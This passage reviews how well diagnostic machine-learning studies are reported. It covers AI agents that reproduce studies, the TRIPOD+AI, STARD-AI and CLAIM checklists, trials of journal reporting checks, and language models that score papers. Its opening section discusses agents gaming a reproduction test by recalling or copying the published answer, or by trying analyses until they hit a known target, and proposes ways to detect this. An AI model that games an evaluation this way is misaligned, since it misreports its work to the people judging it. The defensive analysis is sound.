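A language model may have been trained on the paper it is supposed to repeat, or on articles about it, and could then report the published answer without computing it. In the Alzheimer's experiment, the agents could have done this even without such training, because the prompt contained the abstract with its results. They evidently did not copy the numbers, since they got most of them wrong. Copying is harder to rule out for the yes-or-no findings. All 22 were true in the original papers, so an agent that always agreed with the abstract would have got every one right.

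In the registry study, a grader gave no credit for answers that the agent had recalled, copied or looked up. The grader read the agent's report but not its complete code, so it could have missed some cases. If recall had helped a lot, the agent should have done better on famous papers, but it repeated an average of 74% of the claims in the ten most-cited papers and 76% in the other ten. This is weak evidence that recall didn't help much, because the famous papers are mostly older and their data are harder to recover.

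An agent can also use the published answer without copying it. If it knows that the target is 71.6%, it can try one reasonable analysis after another until a result comes close, so the match could be luck even though the code is real. Hiding the results section and allowing only one final submission would prevent this.

Testing agents on recent studies also reduces the risk that they recall the published results instead of reproducing them. *BioStudyBench (2026)* accepts only biomedical studies that first became public on or after 1 July 2026, so models trained before then cannot have seen them. Another check would be to shuffle the diagnoses in the data, as Yagis and colleagues did with brain scans. If an agent still reports the published accuracy, it cannot have got that figure from the data.

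### Whether agents could replace checklists

An agent test measures whether a study is described well enough to repeat, which a checklist can only approximate. It also gives more weight to the omissions that matter for repeating the study, since a missing funding statement would not affect an agent. The cost is modest, at about $12 per attempt in *RECLAIM*.

But the result depends on the agent as well as the paper. A later model might reproduce a study that GPT-4o could not by guessing the missing settings correctly, even though the paper's reporting has not improved. Agents also start from data that has already been collected. Given the heart-sound team's labelled recordings, an agent could reproduce the AUC of 0.94 without anyone learning how doctors made the diagnosis or who the other 400 patients were. A checklist would show that both details were missing.

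Data access is the larger obstacle. BioStudyBench's screening rules favour datasets that come in fixed versions and are open to anyone who registers, such as SEER and MIMIC-IV, a collection of American hospital records. The rules exclude restricted collections such as UK Biobank and data "available on request". Most diagnostic studies would probably fail such a screen because hospitals rarely release patients' records.

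Researchers with access to the data a study used may still end up with a different sample. *Leveraging MIMIC Datasets for Better Digital Health (2025)* reports that researchers who tried to repeat mortality-prediction studies often ended up with samples at least 25% larger or smaller than the original. To avoid this, teams would need to archive the exact version of the data and the list of patients they used.

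When patient records are private, a hospital could run the agent on its own computers and publish only the code and the comparison with the paper. No outside company would need to see the records if the model also ran locally, as three of the four models did in Salunkhe and colleagues' study. Journals could ask for such a run before publication, while the data and the people who know them are still available. Papers whose teams cannot arrange a run would still need a checklist, as would the parts of every study that came before data collection.

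## The reporting guidelines, and reporting before and after them

Developers of reporting guidelines want authors to use the checklists while writing a paper. Reviewers usually score papers after publication, when it is too late to add a missing detail. Three guidelines matter most for diagnostic machine learning. TRIPOD+AI (2024) covers studies that build or test a model that estimates whether a patient has a disease or will develop one. STARD-AI (2025) covers studies that measure how accurately an AI test detects a disease. CLAIM, the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (2020, updated in 2024), covers AI studies that use medical images.

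### How experts chose the items

For TRIPOD+AI, Collins and colleagues drew up 65 candidate items from the 2015 TRIPOD checklist, other guidelines and reviews of poor reporting. They put these to a Delphi survey, in which experts rate each item anonymously, see the group's ratings, and then rate a revised list. In 2021, 170 people from 22 countries took part in the first round, and 200 from 27 countries took part in the second that winter. An item normally stayed if at least 70% of raters called it desirable or essential. In July 2022, 28 people met online to discuss and vote on 17 of the items. One of these, on involving patients and the public in the research, reached only 69% in the survey but is in the final checklist.

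The checklist has 27 items, divided into 52 parts. Eight parts apply only to papers that build a model and four only to papers that test one. A paper that only builds a model therefore has up to 48 parts to report, compared with 31 on the 2015 checklist. A separate list of 13 items covers the abstract.

STARD-AI extends STARD 2015, the general guideline for studies of diagnostic tests. Sounderajah, Ashrafian and colleagues (2021) published the plan in *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, and Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025) published the finished guideline in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. To develop it, they reviewed the literature, consulted patients and the public, and ran a Delphi survey with more than 240 people. The guideline keeps the structure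 of STARD 2015 and has 40 items, 18 of them new or changed.

John Mongan, Linda Moy and Charles Kahn published the first version of CLAIM in March 2020, with 42 items inspired by STARD. Tejani, Klontzas, Gatti and colleagues (2024) revised it in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, after a two-round Delphi survey that 72 people completed. The new version has 44 items, including one on how the images were taken, and lets authors mark an item "not applicable" if they explain why. It also recommends "internal testing" and "external testing" in place of the ambiguous word "validation".

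*Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* (Vinay, Jodalli and colleagues, 2026) graded guidelines with AGREE II, a tool for judging how well a guideline was developed. The original CLAIM scored 29% for rigour of development, while TRIPOD+AI and STARD-AI each scored 99%. The 2024 survey probably closed much of that gap, but the paper did not grade the updated CLAIM.

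### Which checklist suits which paper

The table summarises the main requirements of each checklist. The STARD-AI column follows the wording of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*.

| Topic | TRIPOD+AI | STARD-AI | CLAIM (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Setting, dates and entry criteria; flow through the study; characteristics, including demographics and missing data | Where, when and how the team found them; flow; severity among those with the disease; other diagnoses among those without it | Entry criteria; numbers included and excluded; characteristics in each data set |
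| Reference standard | Definition of the outcome; how and when assessed; assessors' qualifications; blinding | Enough detail to repeat it; reason for the choice; cut-offs; blinding; delay between the two tests | Definition; reason for the choice; source of the labels; disagreement between raters |
| Pre-processing | All steps and quality checks; whether they were similar across social groups | Enough detail to repeat it; devices and software versions | Enough detail to repeat it, such as resizing and normalisation; software settings |
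| Features | Definition and measurement of each; choice of the starting set; rescaling | No separate item | No separate item |
| Evaluation | Performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups; differences between development and test data | Table of test results against true diagnoses; accuracy with its precision; any analysis of errors and bias | Level at which data sets are separate; performance with its uncertainty; analysis of errors; internal and external testing |
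| Sharing | Protocol, registration, data and analysis code; the full model | Protocol, registration, data and code; whether outputs are stored for checking | Protocol; software, trained model or data |

The invented heart-sound paper builds a model, so TRIPOD+AI suits it best. Under that guideline, the paper would have to define all 40 features and describe how they were chosen. STARD-AI covers this only through a general requirement to describe the test in enough detail to repeat it. If a second hospital ran the finished model on its own patients to see how many cases it detects, that would be a test-accuracy study, and STARD-AI would suit it better. The hospital could also use TRIPOD+AI, which covers the testing of existing models, and this would be the better choice if the hospital checked the model's calibration or adjusted the model to its own patients, because STARD-AI has no separate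 item for either.

*Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* makes a similar distinction for dental imaging, recommending STARD-AI for studies on detecting root fractures or cysts and TRIPOD+AI for studies on predicting how a lesion will behave. But many diagnostic papers both build a model and report its accuracy, and neither checklist covers them completely. TRIPOD+AI has no separate item for the severity of patients' disease or for the other diagnoses of people without it, even though both can change a model's sensitivity and specificity considerably. The heart-sound team would benefit from adding those two items from STARD-AI.

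CLAIM is the most specific of the three about neural networks. Its item on training lists the learning rate schedule, the optimiser, the batch size, the type and range of image alterations, and the stopping rule. These include most of the settings that Haibe-Kains and colleagues found missing from Google's breast-screening paper. CLAIM is also the only one with an item on the level at which the training and test data are separate, such as patient or image. Wen and colleagues needed this detail to tell whether Alzheimer's studies had data leakage. TRIPOD+AI's glossary defines test data as having no participants in common with the training data, but its checklist item only requires authors to describe how they used and divided the data.

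The 2024 panel decided not to extend CLAIM to studies that first compute measurements from images, so the guideline suits those studies less well than studies that feed images to a network.

A paper can satisfy the sharing items in TRIPOD+AI without sharing anything, because they require details of whether the code and data are available. The statement "the code is not available" meets the code item. Authors can also state that they did not register the study or write a protocol. McKinney and colleagues explained in *Nature* why they would not release their training code, which would probably have satisfied the code item. Higher compliance with these items would therefore show that authors were more open about what they withhold, which is useful, but would not by itself make their studies easier to reproduce.

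### Reporting before and after TRIPOD

If guidelines improve reporting, reporting should be more complete in papers published after a guideline than in earlier ones. Zamanipoor Najafabadi, Ramspek and colleagues (2020), in *TRIPOD statement*, checked this by comparing 32 articles on prediction models from 2012 to 2014 with 38 from 2016 and 2017, all from the seven general medical journals with the highest impact factors. They left out 2015 as a transition year and scored the articles on Heus and colleagues' strict form.

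Articles reported 74% of applicable items before TRIPOD and 76% after it, a difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 7). For an article with 31 applicable items, 2 points is less than one extra item, and the upper limit of 7 points is about two.

The total changed little because larger gains and losses on individual items mostly cancelled out. Reporting improved for 16 items, worsened for 17 and stayed the same for three. The share of articles with a measure of calibration rose from 66% to 87%, and the share giving the full model rose from 27% to 42%. But the share that properly described their participants fell from 50% to 37%. With so few articles, several of these changes could be due to chance.

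Articles in these journals were also unusually complete to begin with. *Poor reporting of multivariable prediction model studies* found median completeness of 44% using the same form. A guideline may have less to add in journals that already have statisticians and demanding editors, so the result is weak evidence of its effect in the specialist journals that publish most diagnostic models.

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *The reporting of prognostic prediction models for obstetric care was poor*, scored 121 studies, nearly all from leading obstetrics and gynaecology journals, on the same form. The models predict future events such as premature birth, so none is diagnostic. Median adherence was 43.9% for the 44 studies from 2011 to 2015 and 46.7% for the 77 studies from 2016 to 2020.

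Liu and colleagues conclude that there was no improvement, but they report two different P values for this comparison, 0.103 in their table and less than 0.001 in their text. (A P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if nothing had changed.) The value in the table is more likely to be right, because the two groups' scores overlap almost completely and the larger value fits their conclusion. A regression that also accounted for study type found no clear effect of the period either.

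TRIPOD+AI is newer, so there is less evidence about it. *Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality* (Singh, 2025) compared abstracts of orthopaedic AI studies from the 18 months before and the 18 months after the guideline was published in April 2024. Singh scored all 522 abstracts alone, on four of the guideline's 13 items for abstracts.

| Detail in the abstract | Before (214 abstracts) | After (308 abstracts) |
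|---|---|---|
| Measure of performance | 96.7% | 98.4% |
| Number of participants | 82.2% | 75.0% |
| Number with the disease or other outcome | 36.0% | 44.5% |
| Both of these numbers | 32.7% | 39.9% |
| Performance with a confidence interval | 18.7% | 16.6% |
| Study registration | 0.5% | 1.0% |

None of the changes is statistically significant, and no abstract in either period met all four items. The share of abstracts that gave both numbers rose by 7 points, with a confidence interval from about a 1-point fall to a 16-point rise, so a worthwhile improvement is possible. The results for reporting confidence intervals and registration are more discouraging, since neither changed by more than about 2 points.

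Some older guidelines have had better results. Zamanipoor Najafabadi and colleagues cite research that found modest improvements in the reporting of randomised trials after CONSORT and of diagnostic studies after the original STARD. One of the STARD studies found a significant improvement within two years. Research on the guidelines for observational studies and for tumour markers found no clear improvement.

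### Reporting before and after CLAIM

Koçak, Köse and colleagues (2025), in *Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, collected 35 earlier reviews that had used the 2020 checklist to assess imaging studies. Fifteen of these gave the result for every item in every paper, and together they covered 421 different papers from 1997 to 2024. The 35 include Lans and colleagues' review of bone imaging and Roberts and colleagues' review of COVID-19 models, so the results do not independently confirm either.

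The median paper reported 26 of the 42 items, or 68% of those that applied. This implies that about 38 items applied, so the reviewers must have set aside about four per paper.

Koçak and colleagues counted a partly reported item as reported, so their 68% is not directly comparable with the 38.7% that Andaur Navarro and colleagues found with TRIPOD's all-or-nothing rule. The more lenient rule may also explain why pre-processing is not among the items that most papers omitted, although Lans and colleagues judged that only 13% of bone-imaging papers described it correctly.

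Papers published after CLAIM reported a higher percentage of applicable items than earlier papers (P = 0.004), but the number of items they reported was not significantly higher (P = 0.153). The percentage can rise without any change in reporting if reviewers judge fewer items to be applicable. For example, a paper that reports 26 of 40 applicable items scores 65%. If reviewers decide that two of the missing items do not apply, the same paper scores 68% (26 of 38).

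Koçak and colleagues prefer the percentage because it does not penalise a study for omitting irrelevant details. This is fairer for scoring a single paper, but it depends on reviewers deciding consistently what is irrelevant. They judged that the item on the level at which data sets are separate did not apply to at least half of the papers. Any study that divides its data has such a level, so some of those papers probably failed to report it.

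Reporting did not keep improving once CLAIM was available. From 2020 onward, the percentage and the number of items reported both had slightly negative correlations with the year of publication, which could easily be due to chance. Over the whole period from 1997, the correlation between the percentage and the year was only 0.12, so the year accounts for about 1% of the variation between papers.

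Reporting of some individual items did change after 2020. More authors reported how they had decided on the sample size and how participants moved through the study, but fewer described their pre-processing steps or how doctors should use the model. The drop in descriptions of pre-processing matters more to anyone who wants to rebuild a model.

### The items that most papers omit

Koçak and colleagues list 11 items that were missing from more than half of the papers to which they applied:

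- how the team removed information that could identify patients
- how it handled missing data
- the intended sample size and the reason for it
- measures of statistical significance and uncertainty
- methods for explaining the model's decisions, and how the team checked them
- the flow of participants, with a diagram of who was included and excluded
- the demographic and clinical characteristics of the patients in each data set
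- estimates of diagnostic accuracy and their precision
- an analysis of the cases that the model got wrong
- the registration number
- where to find the full study protocol

Most papers probably failed the accuracy item because they did not report the precision of their estimates. The item overlaps with the one on uncertainty, so a team that had calculated confidence intervals could meet most of the requirements of both by adding one column to its results table.

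An error analysis would help a doctor decide whether to use a model. For example, if the heart-sound model missed 20 patients, the doctor would want to know whether most of them had mild narrowing, obesity, or a second valve problem.

A registration number would help readers detect selective reporting. If a team registered a plan to use one cut-off and then reported results for another, readers could see the change. Without the registered plan, they could not know that the first cut-off gave worse results.

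### Why these comparisons cannot settle the cause

All these studies compare papers from two periods, but none includes a similar group of papers whose authors had no access to the guideline. They therefore cannot separate the guideline's effect from the effects of other changes between the periods. Those changes could hide an improvement caused by the guideline or produce one that the guideline did not cause.

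Publication lag probably hid part of any effect the new checklist had in Singh's study. If every paper took a year from submission to publication, only those published in the last six of the 18 months after April 2024, about a third of the total, could have followed the checklist. A 15-point rise in the reporting of confidence intervals among these papers would raise the average for the whole period by only 5 points, which a study of this size would miss more often than not.

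The lag is longer for some items than for others. A team can add a confidence interval while writing the abstract, but it cannot preregister a study that is already over. Singh also points out that awareness spreads slowly. Reports of systematic reviews still omitted many key items seven years after PRISMA, their main guideline, was published.

General trends can have the opposite effect and make a guideline look useful when it is not. The midpoints of Zamanipoor Najafabadi and colleagues' two periods are about three and a half years apart. If reporting had been improving by half a point a year for other reasons, such as better training in statistics, it would have risen by nearly 2 points without TRIPOD, which is almost the whole difference they found. They also compared the earlier articles with later ones that did not cite TRIPOD and found the same 2-point difference.

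Reporting can also get worse for reasons unrelated to a guideline. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared 124 radiology studies of language models from before July 2024 with 122 from the next five months. The cutoff was chosen because TRIPOD-LLM, the version of TRIPOD for language models, was first published online then. The share of studies that gave their full prompts (the instructions to the model) fell from 52% to 30%. Few of the later teams could have known about TRIPOD-LLM when they wrote their papers, so the fall is weak evidence about the guideline's effect, as an equally large rise would have been.

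Researchers can partly account for trends by scoring papers from many years and checking whether the scores jump or their slope changes when the guideline appears. This works best with many papers from before and after that date. The review of CLAIM covers many years, but its earliest papers date from 1997, when image analysis was very different, and a rise in scores that began well before 2020 could produce the gap between the two periods.

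The topics of papers also change. In the seven general journals, 13 of the 32 earlier articles (41%) were about diagnosis, compared with four of the 38 later ones (11%). Andaur Navarro and colleagues found median adherence 4.3 points lower for diagnostic studies than for prognostic ones. If the same gap existed in these journals, the shift away from diagnosis would raise the average by about 1.3 points (30% of 4.3), even if reporting did not improve for either type of study. This estimate is rough because Andaur Navarro's sample contains only machine-learning studies, but it shows that a change of topic could account for most of a 2-point difference.

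Rater judgement is another source of error. Singh ran separate searches for the two periods and then scored every abstract, so probably knew which period each came from. This should matter little for simple items, such as whether an abstract contains a confidence interval, but it matters more for CLAIM, where reviewers have to decide whether a description is detailed enough. The 15 reviews behind the 421 papers had different raters, and reviews of newer techniques contain newer papers, so differences in strictness between teams could look like a change over time. Of the 28 reviews in which several people applied CLAIM, only three tested how well the raters agreed or how consistent they were.

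A guideline also can't improve a paper if its authors never use it. Twenty of the 38 later articles in the general journals referred to TRIPOD, but they were no more complete than the rest. Five included a filled-in checklist and averaged 80%, slightly better than 76%, but the sample is tiny, and authors who attach a checklist may be more careful anyway.

*Reporting checklists* (2026), a commentary on the CLAIM review, cites an earlier study which found that few imaging papers included a completed CLAIM checklist and that many of those checklists contained errors. Filling in a checklist does not guarantee a complete paper. One STARD-AI checklist, completed for a study that used acoustic features, gives a location in the paper for 39 of the 48 parts and leaves nine blank, including sample size, error analysis, and the availability of data and code. An editor who read the form could have asked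 about those gaps, so the effect of a checklist may depend on whether journals enforce it.

### Whether there are too many checklists

Vinay and colleagues searched for open-access reporting guidelines for AI in healthcare and found 27 from 2020 to 2025, 18 of which came out in the last two years. The true number is probably higher because the search left out guidelines behind a paywall, although the list also includes some tools that aren't reporting guidelines, such as the risk-of-bias tool PROBAST+AI.

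A team that builds and tests a model to detect fractures on X-rays could reasonably use TRIPOD+AI (52 parts), STARD-AI (48) and CLAIM (44) together. The team would then have 144 parts to check, and the journal may limit the paper to a few thousand words. Zamanipoor Najafabadi and colleagues doubt that authors can follow every relevant guideline within such limits, especially in the abstract. Vinay and colleagues describe STARD-AI's length as a possible barrier to its use.

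The checklists overlap, so the burden is smaller than it looks from the total. All three cover entry criteria, sample size, missing data, funding and the study protocol, so one good paragraph on how the team recruited its patients would satisfy several items. Authors can also put details in a supplement. Choosing a checklist may be harder than filling it in, particularly for a team without a statistician.

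The number of checklists can't explain why reporting was originally poor, because the papers that Andaur Navarro and colleagues scored came out before any of the 27 guidelines. Hardly any of the teams said they had followed TRIPOD. If authors ignored one well-known checklist, reducing 27 to a handful would not be enough to fix reporting.

Separate checklists make sense when studies differ in what another team would need to know to repeat them, as with language models. Collins and colleagues did not consider language models when they developed TRIPOD+AI, and aimed it mainly at models that do not generate text or images. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can give different diagnoses for the same patient. To repeat a study, another team needs the exact model version, the date of use, the full prompt, the settings that control the randomness, and the number of times the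 researchers asked each question.

The number of attempts can greatly change the result. Suppose a model gives the right diagnosis for a difficult scan 60% of the time. If the researchers ask it five times and count the case as correct when any answer is right, the model will succeed about 99% of the time (1 − 0.4⁵). Readers who don't know the scoring rule would think the model rarely misdiagnoses such scans.

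Suh and colleagues found that 23% of the 246 radiology studies they reviewed gave the number of attempts, 28% gave the exact version of the model and 36% gave the date of use. General checklists cover some of these details, such as software versions, but TRIPOD+AI and CLAIM have no item on prompts or repeated questions.

There is much less reason to have several checklists for language models alone. TRIPOD-LLM extends TRIPOD+AI, and MI-CLEAR-LLM covers studies of how accurate language models are in healthcare. The 44-item *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (2026) came out in February. Kottlors, Iuga and colleagues (2026) published another set for radiology, *Guidelines for Reporting Studies on Large Language Models in Radiology*. A radiologist testing a language model on chest X-rays could use any of the four, so scores from different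 reviews will again be hard to compare.

One common checklist with short additions for images, recorded signals and language models would avoid much of this duplication. TRIPOD already works partly this way. Researchers with data from several hospitals follow TRIPOD+AI and also consult TRIPOD-Cluster for the details that matter only when patients come in groups.

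## Journal experiments with reporting checks

Papers published after TRIPOD were hardly more complete than earlier ones, but journals can do more than endorse a guideline. They can ask reviewers to check for missing details, require authors to submit a completed checklist, or have an expert read each manuscript. Researchers have tested some of these checks in randomised trials, which compare similar manuscripts under review at the same time and so avoid the main weakness of before-and-after studies.

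These experiments covered reports of clinical trials in which researchers assign patients to treatments at random, and protocols, the plans researchers write before a trial. The matching guidelines are CONSORT for reports and SPIRIT for protocols. None of the experiments involved diagnostic machine learning.

The results probably apply in part to machine-learning studies. Medical journals rely on unpaid expert reviewers whatever the subject of a paper, and many of the reporting items are similar, such as how the outcome was defined and what the assessors knew when they judged it. Machine-learning papers also omit more, so a check could catch more. But CONSORT dates from 1996 and is familiar to people who run trials, whereas hardly any of the teams in Andaur Navarro and colleagues' review said they had followed TRIPOD. Some omissions also can't be fixed at the journal stage. The heart-sound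 team could easily add its filter frequencies, but it could not report patients' ethnicity if nobody had recorded it.

### Reminding peer reviewers

In *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023) ran two trials, one on trial reports at seven journals, including *The BMJ* and *PLOS ONE*, and one on protocols at *BMJ Open*, also one of the seven. They randomly assigned each manuscript to one of two groups once its first reviewer had accepted the invitation. For half of the manuscripts, the editorial office emailed reviewers the ten most important and poorly reported items and asked them to request anything missing. The other half went through the usual review.

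Two assessors who did not know the group assignments then scored the published articles on the ten items. An item counted only if the article reported every part of it.

| | Trial reports | Trial protocols |
|---|---|---|
| Manuscripts randomised | 510 | 245 |
| Published and scored | 243 | 178 |
| Items reported, with reminder | 69.3% | 46.1% |
| Items reported, without reminder | 66.6% | 45.6% |
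| Difference (95% confidence interval) | 2.7 points (−2.6 to 8.0) | 0.5 points (−5.2 to 6.3) |

One item is worth ten points, so both intervals rule out an average gain of one item per article, the smallest effect the researchers had considered worthwhile. The trial reports were fairly complete without the reminder, which left less room for improvement. That does not explain the result for protocols, which still lacked more than half of the items.

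### Where the reminder failed

Ramirez, Chiaborelli and colleagues (2025) read the reviewers' comments on 533 of the manuscripts to find out what had gone wrong (*Do peer reviewers comment on reporting items as instructed by the journal?*). They had no access to comments from the two PLOS journals.

Reviewers who received the email asked for clarification of more of the ten items (21.1%) than those in the other group (13.1%), a difference of 8.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 11.1). At least one reviewer mentioned a reporting guideline for 47% of the manuscripts with a reminder and 24% of those without.

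Ramirez and colleagues report that the difference fell to 4.2 points when they counted only requests about manuscripts that were later published, and to 2.6 points when they counted only requests that authors had carried out. They attribute the drop both to rejected manuscripts and to authors who did not make the requested changes.

The fall to 4.2 points comes from how the percentages were calculated, so rejection is a poor explanation. The numerators included only requests about published manuscripts, but the denominators included the items in all submitted manuscripts, even the rejected ones. Reviewers asked about 308 items in the 150 published manuscripts with a reminder (20.5% of the items in those manuscripts) and 197 in the 152 without (13.0%), a difference of 7.6 points. The reminder therefore had almost the same effect on reviewers of published manuscripts as on reviewers of all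 manuscripts.

The effect shrank further when authors revised their papers. They adequately reported 173 of the 308 requested items (56%) with the reminder and 105 of the 197 (53%) without it. These made up 11.5% and 6.9% of the items in published manuscripts, a difference of 4.6 points, or just under half an item per paper. Both trials' confidence intervals include a gain of that size, so the reminder may have had a small benefit that the trials could not detect.

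Reviewers also missed many omissions. In the protocol trial, the reminded reviewers of each manuscript together asked about an average of two of the ten items, and the published protocols still lacked more than five. Speich and colleagues suggest that reviewers are overworked and may not know the guidelines any better than authors do.

### An expert who checks each manuscript

Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, tested a more demanding check on 24 manuscripts reporting randomised trials submitted to *BMJ Open*. Blanco, then a PhD student who had worked on reporting guidelines for two years, checked 12 of them for eight core CONSORT items. He wrote a report listing what was missing, with an example of good wording for each item, and the editor sent it to the authors with the reviewers' comments. The other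 12 had the usual review.

After revision, the checked manuscripts reported an average of 7.01 of the eight items, and the others reported 5.68. After adjustment for completeness at submission, the difference was 1.43 items (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 2.58), or 18 percentage points (4 to 32).

The journal rejected three manuscripts in each group after review, so Blanco and colleagues had to estimate their final scores. Among the 18 that authors revised, the average rose from 5.01 to 7.45 items with the expert's report and from 5.46 to 5.90 with ordinary peer review alone. Six of the nine manuscripts revised with the report ended with all eight items.

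The expert probably did better than the reminder for two reasons. He looked for every item himself, whereas reviewers had to fit the task in with judging the science. His requests were also harder to misunderstand. A reviewer who writes "please follow CONSORT" leaves the authors to find the omission, but in one example the expert asked them to say exactly who was unaware of the treatment, because "double-blind" was not enough.

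The trials' designs could explain some of the difference. Blanco's trial involved one checker at one journal, and the editors knew which manuscripts he had checked. Blanco's team scored the first revision, while Speich's team scored the published article. A trial with only 12 manuscripts per group can also overestimate an effect by chance.

Other evidence on expert checking is mixed. Speich and colleagues cite Blanco's trial and a 2011 trial of an extra review by a statistician as showing a strong improvement, but Blanco and colleagues describe the 2011 result as only slightly positive and smaller than expected. Expert checking is still the most promising of these options, though journals should not count on a gain of 18 points.

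### Peer review of COVID-19 prediction models

The closest evidence on prediction models is observational. *Minimal reporting improvement after peer review in reports of COVID-19 prediction models* (Hudda, Archer and colleagues, 2023) compared the preprints of 19 papers with the versions journals later published. The models diagnosed COVID-19, predicted its course or identified people at risk. The study excluded models based only on images or sound recordings, so its results do not cover the chest-scan models that Roberts and colleagues reviewed.

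The team scored both versions of each paper on the 2015 TRIPOD checklist. Median adherence was 33% for the preprints and 42% for the journal versions. The median change within each paper was smaller, at 3 percentage points, or about one item. Eleven papers improved, by at most 14 points, and eight had the same score.

Most of the improvement was in items in the discussion sections, such as the implications of the research. Five items appeared less often in the journal versions, including how the team had measured the predictors and the model's full equation, both of which an outsider needs to use or test the model. Journals' word limits may have contributed, since authors sometimes cut technical details to meet them.

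Five of the 19 papers had public reviewers' reports. Reviewers asked about a median of four TRIPOD items per paper, and only one mentioned TRIPOD by name. Papers in the six journals whose websites mentioned TRIPOD had a median adherence of 44%, compared with 42% in the other 13. Mentioning the guideline in the instructions to authors made no visible difference, although a sample of 19 could easily miss a modest effect.

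Hudda and colleagues think less rigorous review during the pandemic probably explains the poor reporting. Their study cannot separate what reviewers contributed from changes that authors and editors may have made on their own. But the small gain they found is close to that in Blanco's trial, where the nine unchecked manuscripts gained 0.44 of eight items, or about 5 percentage points, after ordinary review before the pandemic.

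### Checklists that authors complete themselves

Journals can also require authors to submit a completed checklist, which costs the journal almost nothing. Blanco and colleagues cite a randomised trial of this policy for the ARRIVE guidelines on animal research, which did not show that requiring the checklist made papers more complete. Journals do not always enforce the rule. *BMJ Open* required a CONSORT checklist, but four of the 28 eligible trial reports that its editors sent to reviewers during Blanco's study arrived without one.

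The best evidence for diagnostic AI is on CLAIM, the checklist for AI in medical imaging. *Self-reporting with checklists in artificial intelligence research on medical imaging* (Koçak, Keles and Akinci D'Antonoli, 2024) examined 118 papers that cited CLAIM. Of these, 12 (10%) supplied a completed checklist. Another 70 (59%) mentioned some form of adherence without supplying one, so readers would have to check the claim themselves.

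The researchers then compared the 12 completed checklists with the papers. On average, they could confirm 81% of the items that a paper's authors claimed to have reported, ranging from 57% to 93% across papers. At the average rate, a team that ticked all 42 items would have ticked about eight wrongly. In its summary of the study, the European Society of Radiology therefore advises caution even when a paper comes with a completed checklist.

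*Self-reported checklists and quality scoring tools in radiomics* reports similar results for studies that compute measurements from medical images. Seven of 117 papers (6%) included a checklist or quality score that the authors had filled in, and the researchers could confirm a median of 81% of the items. The authors also rated their own work higher than the researchers did.

Some wrong claims are probably honest mistakes. A team that writes "we normalised the images" may believe it has met the pre-processing item, though another team would still need the formula. A completed checklist is mainly useful to someone who checks it against the paper. Blanco used the authors' checklists to find the relevant passages, which presumably saved time.

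### Checking papers with language models

A language model can apply a checklist to a paper in minutes, so researchers have compared models' answers with people's. In *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT*, He, Bian and colleagues (2025) had experts score 150 published trials on 37 items. Two experts read each paper, and a third settled disagreements. The experts judged 70% of the items adequately reported, 15% inadequately reported or missing, and 15% not applicable. The researchers then gave the same papers to 16 models.

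Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the two best models, agreed with the experts on 80.6% of items. Marking every item as reported would have scored 70%. The best kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.28. An accuracy of 80.6% on these data implies a kappa of at least 0.36, so He's team may have averaged kappa across items or papers, but both values are low.

The models were good at identifying reported details but poor at detecting missing ones, with a best F1 score of 0.385 for missing items. If a model with that score flagged as many items as were actually missing, it would find 326 of the 847 omissions and raise 521 false alarms. The best-scoring model's most common error was to mark an item "not applicable" because the paper did not mention it. In a diagnostic study, such a model might mark the item on missing data "not applicable" because the paper never mentions missing data.

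He and colleagues suggest that models could clear the well-reported items so that experts can concentrate on the rest. But Gemini 2.5 Flash had an F1 of 0.887 for reported items. If it recognised 90% of them, about one in eight of the items it cleared would not have been properly reported or would not have applied, and no expert would check those.

He's team tested models from 2025, without any worked examples in the instructions and without the papers' figures and tables. Newer models may do better, and some of the later results are more encouraging:

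- **Trial abstracts.** Laï-king and Paroubek (2025), in *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models*, reached 85% accuracy on the CONSORT items for abstracts with their best combination of model and instructions. Abstracts are short, which makes omissions easier to spot.
- **Observational studies.** *Agreement between large language models, human reviewers, and authors* (2026) compared ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro with five reviewers and the papers' own authors on 17 rheumatology papers, using the STROBE checklist. All raters together agreed 85% of the time. The models matched the reviewers on standard formatting items but agreed less on complex questions of method, sometimes less than chance would predict.
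- **Heart-scan models.** Garello, Giannini and colleagues (2026), in *Methodological quality of cardiac CT and MRI radiomics studies*, had ChatGPT 5.1 Thinking score 30 papers with two tools for rating methods. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect. On one tool, METRICS, the model's agreement with people (0.70 to 0.85) was close to people's agreement with each other (0.77 to 0.88). On the other, the Radiomics Quality Score, it was clearly lower (0.46 to 0.56, against 0.59 to 0.82).
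- **Prediction models.** *Agentic AI Framework for Hypothesis-to-Report Clinical Research* (2026) used 28 items based on TRIPOD+AI. A language model gave three reports an average score of 96%, and a person gave them 82%.

The last study is the closest to diagnostic machine learning but provides the weakest evidence. An AI system wrote all three reports using the same checklist, so they had few omissions to find. The paper reports a kappa of 0.70, but two raters who pass 96% and 82% of yes-or-no items cannot have a kappa above about 0.32. The averages may weight some items more than others, which could explain the discrepancy.

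Its account of the disagreements is more useful. The language model accepted "available upon request" as code sharing, but the person wanted a public repository. The model's answer was defensible, since TRIPOD+AI's code item does not require sharing. Clearer checklists might prevent some disagreements like this. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) uses disagreements between people and models to find items with ambiguous or overcomplicated wording. Heus and colleagues had found that human raters also struggle with such items.

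### Cost and effect

| Check | Extra work per manuscript | Effect on completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist from authors | Authors' time | No clear gain in one trial on animal research |
| Reminder to reviewers | One email, and more work for unpaid reviewers | 0.5 and 2.7 points, both compatible with no effect |
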